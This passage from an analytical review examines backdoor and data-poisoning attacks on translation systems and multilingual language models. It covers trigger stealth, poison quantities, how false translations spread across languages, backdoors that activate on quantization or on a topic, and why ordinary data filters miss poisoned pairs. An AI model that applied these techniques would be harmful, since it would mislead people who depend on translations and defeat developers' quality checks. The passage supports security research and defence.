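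The trigger also has to go undetected. In *BadNL*, the tense trigger turned the opening of a session of the European Parliament into "I will have been declaring resumed the session", which any English speaker would find odd. One of the word triggers changed "a happy new year" to "a happy new decade". This reads naturally, but triggers of that type succeeded only 73% of the time. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) reports that all the defences it tested worked well against inserted rare words, because they make a sentence ungrammatical.

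Invisible characters and lookalike letters are better at fooling people. In a user study for *BadNL*, ten crowd workers compared 700 original texts with altered versions and rated how well the meaning had survived. The invisible characters did best. Changes were easiest to notice at the start of a text and hardest to notice in the middle, but the translation attacks that insert a sentence worked best at the start. However, the workers rated reviews rather than texts for translation, and they judged similarity of meaning, not whether a text they were seeing for the first time looked suspicious.

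Software can detect triggers that people miss. Li and colleagues concede that a simple spelling check can filter out lookalike letters, and Li, Hu and Luo say much the same about invisible characters. The generated sentences were an attempt to avoid this problem, since they contain only ordinary words in correct grammar. But they add a statement that the author of the source text never made, and anyone who knows the original can see the addition.

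### What gives the translation away

None of these groups asked readers whether they noticed anything wrong with the translations, so a comparison has to rely on the printed examples. "I love German" is plainly out of place at the end of a parliamentary announcement, even to someone who can't read the original. The sentence about the election is harder to notice because it resembles the standard text on many news sites, but it still looks odd in one example, where it appears in the middle of a report about an armed attack. A slur in place of a surname is grammatical, but few readers would overlook it.

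It can be hard to notice that a translation has been cut short. In one example, the speaker in the normal translation wants to talk about "myself and my cell phone and how it changed my life". With the trigger, the sentence ends after "cell phone", with a full stop. The harm depends on what is left out. The translation of a leaflet describing a drug as safe except during pregnancy would be dangerous if it stopped after "safe".

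The attack was less precise on long sentences. For translations of up to 40 words, the shortened version closely matched the corresponding part of the normal one, with BLEU scores of about 95. Above 40 words, the score fell to about 52, so the system was also changing the words that remained. Translations of 20 to 40 words shrank from an average of 27 words to 13, which a reader who sees both texts may notice and a program that compares their lengths certainly could. Chen, Cheng and Huang built a similar attack that often cut much more. When "Brunson" was the second word of a tweet, the typical output was a single word, too short to pass as a translation.

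Changing one word in a fluent sentence, as in "stop refugees", avoids most of these clues because the translation keeps its length and still fits the topic.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, describe a backdoor that has no fixed output. When a chosen name appears in the input, the system favors wording that suits the context but has a certain slant, such as a positive or an insulting tone. German "sparsam", for example, can mean "thrifty" or "stingy", and a slanted system could use one or the other depending on whom the sentence describes. They tested the method on translation, summaries and general text, and the slanted translation systems largely kept their BLEU scores. Even a bilingual reader may not be able to call a single such translation wrong, because the bias appears only when someone compares translations about different people. The method normally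 requires control over training, since an attacker who wanted to plant examples instead would first have to write slanted translations for many different contexts.

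## Experiments on multilingual translation systems

In the experiments on parallel data and back-translation, attackers poison training data for the language pair they target. Many current systems use one network for dozens or hundreds of languages, so an attacker can also poison the data for one language pair to affect translations in another. In 2024, Wang and colleagues planted false translations only in the data for Malay and Javanese, and some of them also appeared when the system translated from Indonesian into English. Overall translation quality mostly stayed the same. One kind of poison made the system much worse at translating Malay into Javanese, but its average score over all languages did not change.

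### One network for six languages

The data came from a WMT contest described in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Large-Scale Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wenzek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2021). The contest covered English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, and systems had to translate each language into the other five, which makes 30 directions. Of the 98.78 million sentence pairs, 54.08 million are Indonesian-English and only 0.43 million are Malay-Javanese.

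Wang and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch on all of these pairs, then repeated each experiment by fine-tuning M2M-100, a public model for 100 languages, on the same data. To save computation, they planted eight false translations in the same model. For example, "Ford" became "Tesla", Indonesian "tua" (old) became "new", and "katapel" (slingshot) became "snowfall". They used 1,024 poisoned pairs, but it is unclear whether this was per false translation or in total. The poison therefore made up 0.001% to 0.008% of all training pairs, and 0.2% to 1.9% of the Malay-Javanese ones.

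### How a false translation spreads

The system has one dictionary of 256,000 words and word pieces for all six languages. When "tua" occurs in a Malay sentence and in an Indonesian one, the network receives the same number both times. It has to tell the languages apart by the surrounding words and by a tag that names the language. Wang and colleagues write the probability of a translated word as

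$$P(t \mid s, c, l)$$

where *t* is the translated word, *s* the source word, *c* the context and *l* the language tag. They suggest that enough poison strengthens the link between *s* and *t* until the network disregards *c* and *l*. The false translation then follows the source word into other languages.

The planted words are also English, so "snowfall" or "new" appears in the middle of a Javanese sentence in a poisoned pair. From this pair, which is labeled Malay-Javanese, the network learns to link an Indonesian word directly with an English one. It doesn't have to learn a false meaning in Javanese and carry it over into English. A false translation made only of Javanese words would be much less likely to appear in English text.

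Research on ordinary language models supports part of this explanation. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and one other language, varying only which word pieces the two languages shared. They then taught each model, in English, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. In Spanish, the model was right 74.6% of the time with the natural overlap between the two vocabularies but only 42.7% with separate vocabularies, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. For languages less closely related to English, such as Turkish and Arabic, sharing a word piece could also make the model treat its two uses as similar when their meanings differed.

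These models did not translate and were not poisoned, so the results show only that shared words carry associations between languages, not that the language tag has no effect in a poisoned network. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of tagging sentences, and the choice affected which translation directions suffered most. This suggests that the tags still influence the network's output somewhat.

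### Three kinds of poison

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of poisoned sentence pairs. In the first, they inserted the trigger into a random Malay sentence and the toxin into its Javanese translation, which usually made both ungrammatical. In the second, the Malay sentence used the trigger naturally, and they replaced the trigger's correct Javanese translation with the toxin. In the third, they took an Indonesian sentence and its English translation, falsified one word, and labeled the pair as Malay-Javanese. Because real sentences with these triggers were scarce, they used a language model to generate most of the text for the second and third kinds.

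The table gives the success rates for the systems trained from scratch. Each rate is an average over three training runs and all applicable false translations (six for directions from Malay and eight for directions from Indonesian).

| Direction | Inserted words | Replaced words | Misfiled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
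| Indonesian to English | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| Malay to English | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Wang and colleagues summarise the effect on Indonesian-English as a success rate of about 20%, but only the misfiled sentences reached it. Spread is least surprising in this case, because those sentences are Indonesian and English with the wrong label. With the other two kinds, about 13% of translations contained the toxin. Attacks on bilingual systems succeeded far more often, at rates of 87% and more for "illegal immigrants" on a large system. Still, the 13% rate means that a few poisoned pairs in a small dataset sometimes overrode whatever correct translations the 54 million Indonesian-English pairs contained.

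The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because this loose count includes uses of a common word such as "new" that the attack didn't cause, and Wang and colleagues give no rate for a clean model for comparison.

Fine-tuning the public model gave similar results for Indonesian-English, between 13.1% and 16.9%. Fine-tuning had made the attack by Xu and colleagues much easier, but their fine-tuning dataset was small. Here, the fine-tuning data was the whole collection of 98.78 million pairs, so the poisoned examples were mixed with more clean ones.

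### A damaged direction behind a steady average

The test set for general quality was FLORES-101, a collection of English sentences that professionals translated into 100 other languages. The table shows BLEU scores for the systems trained from scratch.

| Training data | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to English | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 33.7 | 20.6 |
| Inserted words | 16.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 |
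| Replaced words | 16.5 | 33.7 | 20.8 |
| Misfiled sentences | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.6 |

Attacks that inserted or replaced words left BLEU almost unchanged, lowering no score by more than 0.2 points either in this experiment or after fine-tuning. Replacing words even raised the Malay-to-Javanese score, by 0.5 points in this experiment and 0.6 after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra data. The existing Malay-Javanese pairs contain many errors, while the language model's sentences were simple and clean apart from the one false word. Poisoned data about immigrants had similarly improved a small German-English system.

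The misfiled sentences lowered the score for Malay to Javanese by 4.8 points, nearly a third of its value. Wang and colleagues blame the large amount of text in other languages that had entered the Malay-Javanese data. The network may, for instance, have learned to answer some Malay sentences in English, which would match almost nothing in a Javanese reference translation. But the average was 20.6 both before and after. If one of *K* directions changes by *d* points and the others stay the same, the average changes by

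$$\frac{d}{K} = \frac{-4.8}{30} = -0.16$$

This loss alone would have lowered the average from 20.6 to about 20.4, but gains of roughly 0.2 points in each of the other 29 directions cancelled it. After fine-tuning, the score for Malay to Javanese fell from 17.0 to 13.2, while the average fell only from 23.3 to 23.2. A developer would take such small changes in the average for ordinary variation between training runs.

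Even a complete failure in one direction would be easy to miss in the average score. If the system had scored zero from Malay to Javanese, the average would have fallen by 0.53 points, about the gap between the first and second systems in the 2021 contest, which scored 33.89 and 33.34. The contest also had a 101-language track with 10,100 directions, where losing 16 points in one direction would lower the average by less than 0.002.

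Developers compete on averages of this kind. Wenzek and colleagues report that the contest ranked each system by a single average, but a system's rank is a poor guide to its performance in any one direction. The system in *Data Processing Matters* (Sutawika and Cruz, 2021), for example, came sixth overall but first for Indonesian to Javanese. A low score for Malay to Javanese would not have looked suspicious either, since it was one of the five directions in which the best systems had improved least on the organisers' baseline.

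Besides this masking, the test set may not contain the trigger. Testing 30 directions does not solve this problem, because they all use the same English originals and their translations. A subject missing from the originals is therefore missing from every direction.

In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found that averages also hide large differences between languages when developers compare multilingual language models. One model beat another by 49 percentage points on average over 23 languages, but the margin ranged from a lead of 93 points in Hebrew to a loss of 21 in English. They point out that translation researchers have long reported results for groups of languages or directions as well as overall averages. Grouping would have made the fall of 4.8 points easier to notice here, because it would have lowered an average over the ten directions that involve Javanese by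 0.48 points, and an average over the five directions into Javanese by 0.96. Listing all 30 scores beside those of the previous version would have been even better.

Such a list exposes only the misfiled sentences. If the attacker inserts or replaces words instead, a developer who reads every score will find nothing wrong in any of the directions shown here. Closer reporting would therefore push a careful attacker towards these two methods, which succeed less often in Indonesian-English. Data filters also catch the misfiled sentences most easily, and Wang and colleagues consider them the least practical of the three.

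### Fifty translations and one reader

Wang and colleagues also asked one native speaker each of Malay and Indonesian to rate 50 translations from English for accuracy and fluency on a scale from 1 to 10. The poisoned model was the one trained on data with inserted words.

| Direction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Fluency, clean | Fluency, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Malay | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
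| English to Indonesian | 7.4 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

They conclude that accuracy dropped only slightly, but the sample is too small to establish even that. They don't report how much the ratings varied, but if the difference between the two ratings of a sentence had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for 50 sentences would be about 0.6 points either way. The drop of 0.3 for Indonesian would then be compatible with anything from a real loss of 0.9 to a gain of 0.3. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, it usually takes about 1,500 source sentences to rank two translation systems of similar quality reliably, thirty times as many as in this sample.

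Rare damage is even harder to rule out. Even if none of 50 randomly chosen translations had contained a serious new error, such errors could still occur in up to 6% of all translations. Because each language had only one reader, it is also impossible to tell how much the scores depend on that person's care and taste.

The choice of directions also limits the test, because both start from English, whereas the poison was in Malay-Javanese and the target was Indonesian to English. A Javanese speaker reading translations from Malay would have been better able to notice damage. The ratings are consistent with good general quality, but they add very little to the BLEU scores.

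### Which false translations spread

Wang and colleagues ran a larger series of tests with inserted words and 4,096 poisoned pairs, trying ten false translations for each of several word types. They replaced nouns with unrelated nouns and most adjectives with their opposites. Some trigger words exist in both Malay and Indonesian, and others only in Indonesian.

| Type of trigger | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English |
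|---|---|---|
| Noun in both languages | 84.3% | 19.3% |
| Noun in Indonesian only | – | 32.0% |
| Adjective in both languages | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Adjective in Indonesian only | – | 19.0% |
| Nonsense word | 90.9% | 10.2% |
| Number, one digit altered | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Number, something added | 57.8% | 0.3% |

Words that only Indonesian uses spread to English more often than shared words did. Wang and colleagues think this is translation collision again, because a shared word has more correct translations in the data as a whole. Collision can't be the full explanation, because the nonsense words had no correct translations to compete with and still spread only 10% of the time. With ten cases of each type, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

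Attacks on numbers hardly spread beyond the poisoned translation direction. Translation systems normally copy numbers unchanged, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this behavior is hard to change, especially when the poisoned data keeps the number and only adds to it. The Indonesian-English results fit this explanation, but in the poisoned direction, attacks that added to a number worked better than attacks that altered its digits.

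Changes to numbers rarely spread, which limits the harm, since a wrong figure is one of the hardest errors for a reader to notice. The nouns that spread best tended to produce obvious nonsense. For example, an Indonesian sentence about Goliath's defeat by slingshot became "With the snowfall he had, he finally got to be defeated". A change from "religious" to "irreligious" would be more credible, and adjectives of that type spread about a fifth of the time.

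As Wang and colleagues added poisoned pairs, the attack's success rate rose for translation from Malay and Indonesian into Javanese but stayed at roughly 20% to 30% in the other directions. This steady average might mean that two or three of the ten false translations tested spread easily and the rest hardly at all, but the published averages are not detailed enough to confirm this.

Training practice also affects how much weight the poison has. Developers show the network small datasets more often than their size warrants, because otherwise it would learn little about small languages. The standard method draws from a dataset with $n_i$ pairs with a probability proportional to

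$$n_i^{1/T}$$

where a higher *T* favours small datasets more. Wang and colleagues used *T* = 1.5. A given Malay-Javanese pair then comes up $(54.08/0.43)^{1/3} \approx 5$ times as often as a given Indonesian-English pair, and so does any poison among them. When they varied *T*, success in Malay-Javanese changed noticeably, while success in Indonesian-English hardly moved. Drawing equally from all datasets gave the highest success in the poisoned direction and the lowest in Indonesian-English. Favouring small languages thus seems to worsen the local damage more than the spread.

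### Poison in Tamil

If false translations spread between languages through shared words, those planted in a language with its own script should not spread. Wang and colleagues tested this by poisoning the Tamil-Javanese dataset, the smallest at 70,000 pairs. They planted ten false translations, most with triggers in Tamil script. One rendered the Tamil word for "vaccine" as "harmful vaccine".

| Direction | Success rate |
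|---|---|
| Tamil to Javanese (poisoned) | Nearly 90% |
| Tamil to English | About 62% |
| Tamil to Indonesian | About 62% |
| English to Javanese, Javanese to Indonesian | Low |
| English to Indonesian | 0% |

The false translations spread to other target languages but hardly at all to other source languages. The English word "vaccine" looks nothing like the Tamil one, so the network did not apply what it had learned about the Tamil word to the English word. This is good evidence that the spread depends on written forms rather than meaning, and it is consistent with the weak transfer that Kallini and colleagues found between separate vocabularies.

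The attack succeeded 62% of the time for Tamil to English, about twice the best result for Indonesian to English, which was 32% for nouns that only Indonesian uses. Wang and colleagues explain that a Tamil word occurs less often in the whole collection than a word that several languages share, so fewer correct examples counteract the poisoned ones. Tamil's separate script therefore protects users of the other languages but puts people who rely on translations from Tamil at greater risk.

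One planted change turned 62 into 62,300, so a Tamil report that at least 62 people had died in an accident was translated as "At least 62,300 people died". Another sentence, about investigators at work during the pandemic, was translated so badly that few readers would have noticed "Covid-15" as a separate error. Such errors are easier to hide in a language that the system already translates badly. The reported BLEU scores all concern poison in Malay-Javanese, so it is unknown whether the Tamil experiment lowered general translation quality.

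### How far the results extend

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay-Javanese is not really a scarce pair; they used it because real data for scarcer languages were hard to obtain. Many of the world's languages have far fewer than 430,000 sentence pairs with any other language. The researchers' argument that small languages are the easiest to poison is plausible, since few people can check the data and audits have found much faulty text in it, but their experiments only simulate scarcity. A system trained on very little text in a language might learn a planted phrase more readily, as the Tamil result suggests, or might not learn it at all.

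The experiments also cover only six languages, and the choice favours the attack because Malay and Indonesian are closely related and share much of their vocabulary. Alastruey and colleagues also use a dictionary of 256,000 pieces, but for more than 1,000 languages, so many languages must share pieces or split their words into shorter ones. This could help a false translation reach more languages, or it could equally weaken the effect, because each piece would have many more legitimate uses. It is also unclear how effective poisoned data in one small language pair would be among the data for hundreds of other languages.

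All the systems in these experiments were encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the source sentence and another writes the translation. Wang and colleagues justified this choice partly by the poorer results of decoder-only models, which use a single network for both tasks, as most large language models do. That reason has become much weaker since 2024. Alastruey and colleagues built their system in both forms, starting from the same language model, so the older design is still in use but no longer the obvious choice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reports of backdoors spreading between languages in large language models, with results ranging from over 90% in GPT-4o to no spread in a simplified test of three other models.

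## Evidence from large language models that translate

The experiments described so far used dedicated translation models, most of them built before 2025. General-purpose language models now do a good deal of translation. Human raters at WMT in 2025 ranked one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, best for Russian, and both Google and Meta have built translation systems on top of such models. Their share of all translation is hard to estimate, partly because people often ask for translations during conversations about other things.

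Experiments suggest that a backdoor can also leave a language model's ordinary output almost unchanged, and that a rare trigger needs few poisoned examples. The main difference is that some language models connect words by meaning across languages, so a backdoor can spread to translations and paraphrases of its trigger.

### Backdoored translations in 2026

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OPBackdoor*, trained two general language models to slant their translations of product reviews for or against certain products. The attack succeeded in about 95% to 98% of the intended cases, and the models correctly handled more than 99% of the reviews without the target product. This is direct evidence that a backdoored language model can keep translating properly. But accuracy on product reviews reveals little about how the models would translate news or contracts. The attackers also controlled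 the training, so the experiment doesn't show what an outsider could achieve by planting text on the web.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used two older translation models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, but the weakness they studied also affects language models. Quantization activates their backdoor, so it needs no trigger word. This common step compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which lets it run on a small device. The compressed model swaps friend and enemy when it translates military messages from English into Ukrainian.

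| Model | Version | BLEU on a general test | Friend or enemy terms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full | 22.9 | 0% |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 17.3 | 56% |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit | 17.2 | 82% |
| M2M100 | Full | 33.4 | 0% |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 27.1 | 83% |
| M2M100 | 4-bit | 31.3 | 85% |

A loss of 5 or 6 BLEU points is easy to notice, so these backdoors are well hidden only if developers test the full model and users run a compressed one. The 4-bit version of M2M100 is more worrying because it lost only 2.1 points. Compression itself may account for some of the loss, although the 8-bit method normally reduces quality very little. The success rates are probably higher than the attack would achieve in real use, because a language model wrote the training and test messages from the same templates. Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that this regularity may have made the swaps easier to learn.

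They also attacked two small language models. After compression, these models summarized political texts with a right-wing slant. Scores on a knowledge test fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. A provider that offers several compressed versions of a model therefore has to test each one, whether or not the model is a dedicated translator.

### How many poisoned examples a language model needs

Most other work on language models measures tasks that are easier to score than translation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoned documents in the training text were meant to teach them to write gibberish after a certain string. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20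 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The 250 poisoned documents are not directly comparable with 250 sentence pairs because the documents are much longer. They averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 420,000 in total, about as much text as several thousand sentence pairs.

The researchers also taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They did this with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarise the results with the formula

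$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

where *n* is the size of the training set and *b* the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant when *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker has to raise *b* by

$$\frac{\ln\left(\ln 50{,}000 \,/\, \ln 500\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 5$$

A hundred times as much data thus requires only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the results about as well, so the exact figure means little, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly depends only weakly on *n*.

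The extra examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo were ordinary questions and answers in English, and none showed the correct response to the three Latin words. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which correct translations of the trigger raised the amount of poison needed.

What counts as a correct example is less clear for a language model that translates. Its training data contains the words for "refugees" in a vast number of German and English sentences, only a few of them paired with translations. The unpaired sentences might protect the model by helping it learn what the words mean, or they might do little because they never show one phrase as the translation of the other. None of these experiments tested this, so it is uncertain whether a few hundred poisoned documents could corrupt the translation of a common phrase.

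Later training weakens backdoors in language models, as it does in translation systems. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened Pythia's backdoor. Training the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it, and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, these examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would have no particular reason to include them.

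Switching languages is a convenient backdoor behaviour for researchers to study because software can recognise it reliably and weak models can do it as well as strong ones. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately planted harmless triggers of this kind in its family of English-French language models and released the models so that others could study them. But a reader who asked for an English translation and got German would notice at once, so these experiments are better evidence of how easily a model learns a backdoor than of how well a false translation would stay hidden.

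### Whether a backdoor spreads between languages

In the six-language translation system, false translations spread mainly through words spelled alike in several languages. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some language models also respond to a trigger's meaning. The researchers poisoned the training examples for one or two languages so that a model misbehaved when a request ended with "I like this topic". They translated that sentence into other languages and tested whether the translations also triggered the misbehaviour. Depending on the experiment, the model was meant to reply with a hateful phrase, refuse a reasonable request or name a defunct airline.

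They trained their main open model, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages and poisoned a fifth of the examples in one language. The hateful reply appeared in at least 99% of tests in that language but spread unevenly to the others. When they poisoned the Chinese examples, it appeared in 74% of English tests and 0.3% of Russian tests. Poisoning two languages made the attack spread much more, and in GPT-4o, poisoning French or Chinese alone spread it almost completely.

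Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, obtained much less consistent results with three models of similar size. The models judged how toxic texts were in six languages, and the trigger was the same two letters in all of them. Both groups' published averages include the poisoned languages, where the attack nearly always works better, so they overstate how well it spreads to other languages. The table leaves those languages out where the published results allow it.

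| Study | Model | Poisoned languages | Average success in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Portuguese and Vietnamese | 66% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | French or Chinese | Over 99% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Gemma, 7 billion | One of six | 66% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One of six | 11% |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Aya, 8 billion | One of six | 1% |
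| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* | Models with 1 to 4 billion | One language | None |

The last result, from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, suggests that small models don't transfer backdoors at all. In experiments by He and colleagues, larger versions of BLOOM were more vulnerable, but size cannot fully explain the results. In one of their attacks, the smallest BLOOM, with 560 million parameters, reached about half the average success rate of the largest. Even if it succeeded every time in the two poisoned languages, its average success rate in the other ten would still be roughly 15%. Gemma, Llama and Aya are about equally large, yet their results range from 66% to 1%.

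How well a model handles the languages probably matters more. BLOOM's backdoors generally spread least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which were missing from its original training data. A backdoor planted in Thai spread to other languages only 3.7% of the time on average in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which seems to handle Thai poorly, but 95% of the time in GPT-4o. The ability that makes a model a good translator may therefore also help backdoors spread between languages.

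The training data also differed. BLOOM received clean examples in all the other languages, which may have reinforced its normal behaviour there. He and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT models only on the poisoned language, so the spread in GPT-4o may have been greater than it would be after ordinary multilingual training.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Llama 3 seemed almost immune, with average attack success rates below 12%, when He and colleagues counted only hateful replies and refusals in English. The rates rose considerably when they also counted replies in the language of the request. A test that counts only one form of the attacker's output can therefore miss a backdoor that has spread.

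None of these attacks changes a word in a translation. The closest is inserting the airline's name, which spread less in BLOOM than the other kinds of misbehaviour. When He and colleagues poisoned a single language, the name appeared in more than a quarter of another language's replies in only one case, from English to Chinese (49%). In GPT-4o it spread nearly everywhere. A planted mistranslation could therefore probably spread through meaning in the strongest models, but nobody has shown this in the experiments described here.

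### Topics as triggers

A trigger can also be a topic, regardless of wording. When He and colleagues used sports as a trigger, GPT-4o refused requests about sports in nearly every test, including tests in languages without poisoned examples.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared such triggers with fixed words. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write more negatively or more positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more negative text. The unaltered model scored 0.13. Negative attacks with fixed words raised the average to 0.17–0.22, while those triggered by the topic itself raised it to 0.21–0.48. Positive attacks had little effect, with no score below 0.10, perhaps because the model was already so positive.

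The strongest topic attack learned from text written by GPT-4, so better examples may explain part of its lead. Das and colleagues also assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison up to all of the fine-tuning data, which an outsider could not do.

Das and colleagues measured general performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Most backdoored models scored within 0.05 of the unaltered model's 0.46, and the strongest topic attack matched it on average. They conclude that the attacks largely preserve the model's usefulness. But guessing among four answers gives 0.25, so a loss of 0.05 is almost a quarter of the unaltered model's margin over guessing. MMLU also does not measure whether a model that writes negatively about Biden has become more negative about other politicians.

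In translation, a backdoor triggered by a topic would affect far more text than one triggered by a phrase like "help refugees", but it would also be much more likely to appear in a test. If 1 sentence in 100 concerned refugees, a random sample of 2,213 sentences would contain about 22 of them. Whether the backdoor stayed hidden would then depend on how strongly it slanted the wording. A slightly harsher synonym in each of the 22 sentences would barely change the score, but a human rater would probably notice 22 reversed meanings.

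### Intactness in a model with many tasks

Xu and colleagues defined global intactness by how an attack affects translations of general test sentences. A general language model also answers questions, summarises documents and writes code, so a tester has to decide which of these the definition covers. A backdoor could damage arithmetic while leaving translation intact, or the reverse.

The usual benchmarks don't show whether a backdoor leaves translation quality intact. The poisoned Pythia model scored within 0.01 of the clean one on eight benchmarks, but these measure skills such as science knowledge and common sense. He and colleagues also found little change on four multilingual benchmarks, but their results for individual languages were more mixed. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all four backdoored versions of BLOOM scored 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points lower in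 Thai than the clean model. On a test of everyday reasoning, they scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher. Differences of this size may be due to chance, but they could also hide a real loss in a language that the model knows poorly.

Beniwal and colleagues' experiments show a clearer loss. When they poisoned one language in Aya, the model's accuracy on ordinary texts in that language was 2 to 8 points lower than when they poisoned a different language. Averaged over all six languages, the difference was only about a point. The system's average likewise obscured the fall in Malay-Javanese translation quality.

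Choosing a model for comparison is also harder than it was for translation systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* checks a different backdoor, which made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, by comparing three versions of the model: the original, one fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones.

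| Test (100 questions each) | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The backdoored model did better on all three knowledge tests than the model trained without poisoned data, but much worse than the original model. Fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop, partly because the models had learned to answer in free text and often failed to give the letter of the correct option. However, a customer who downloads the finished model would compare it with the original and might reject it for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

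A backdoor can also affect inputs that resemble its trigger. In tests of the language-switching backdoor, Pythia sometimes switched to German for similar triggers right after poisoning, but further training on clean text quickly corrected this. In GPT-4o, however, four paraphrases of "I like this topic" set off the backdoor more than 95% of the time. He and colleagues present this as a strength of the attack, since rewording a request doesn't prevent it. It is also a weakness for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because more readers could come across the errors. For example, if a model like this changed "help refugees" to "stop refugees", it might also change "support asylum seekers".

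The error could also appear outside translation. A model that has learned to associate refugees with stopping them might summarise a German article wrongly or give a false answer to a question about refugee policy. Local intactness would then require the model to handle "help" and "refugees" correctly in every task where they appear. Testing only translations would miss these errors, although they might be the first thing users notice.

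Even for translation alone, requests to a language model take many forms. A dedicated system receives a sentence and the names of two languages, while a language model's user may ask for a formal or simple translation, paste in a whole document, or request a summary in another language. A backdoor might activate for some of these requests and not others. Testing 30,000 sentences with just 20 instructions each would take 600,000 translations.

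## Tests of defences

Developers can rarely guess the trigger, so most tested defences are designed to work without knowing it. Some filter the training data, some change how the system learns, and some check each sentence when a user submits it. The best stop many attacks with almost no loss of general translation quality. However, they work much better against added words and odd symbols than against a fluent replacement such as "stop refugees", and researchers have run few tests on languages with little data.

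### Ordinary data filters

Developers already filter the text they collect from the web, and Xu and colleagues tested whether this is enough to keep out poisoned text. They downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the website of the UN refugee agency and added 144 poisoned sentence pairs to their copies. They ran Bitextor, the parallel data miner behind one of the largest public collections, with its quality filter on a strict setting, and repeated the procedure with correct versions of the sentence pairs. On average, Bitextor kept 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the correct ones.

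The effect on training depends on the share of poisoned pairs in the filtered data. If 100 poisoned and 100 correct pairs enter the filter, about 35 poisoned and 42 correct pairs remain, so the ratio of poisoned to correct pairs falls by only a sixth. The test used so few pairs that even this small reduction may be partly due to chance.

The filter has little effect because it gives each sentence pair a single score for how likely the two sides are to be translations of each other, and in a poisoned pair of 25 words, 24 may match perfectly. A stricter threshold would not help much because it would also reject the work of honest translators, who add, drop and rephrase words too.

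In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried two other common filters on their poisoned Malay-Javanese pairs. One estimates which language each sentence is in. The other turns both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. Each filter discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of the pairs.

| Kind of poison | Left after the language filter | Left after the similarity filter |
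|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Replaced words | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Misfiled sentences | 50.7% | Nearly 100% |
| All pairs, for comparison | 80% | 80% |

A filter that discarded pairs at random would keep 80% of the poison. The similarity filter kept more than that, so it raised the poison's share of the data, by about a fifth for replaced words. The poison probably scored well because so many genuine Malay-Javanese pairs are faulty. The language filter removed half of the misfiled sentences, which are in Indonesian and English. It may have missed the other half because the genuine data also contain text in the wrong languages, which used up part of the filter's quota.

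Neither group trained a system on the filtered data, so these tests don't show how much the filters would have reduced the attacks' success or changed BLEU.

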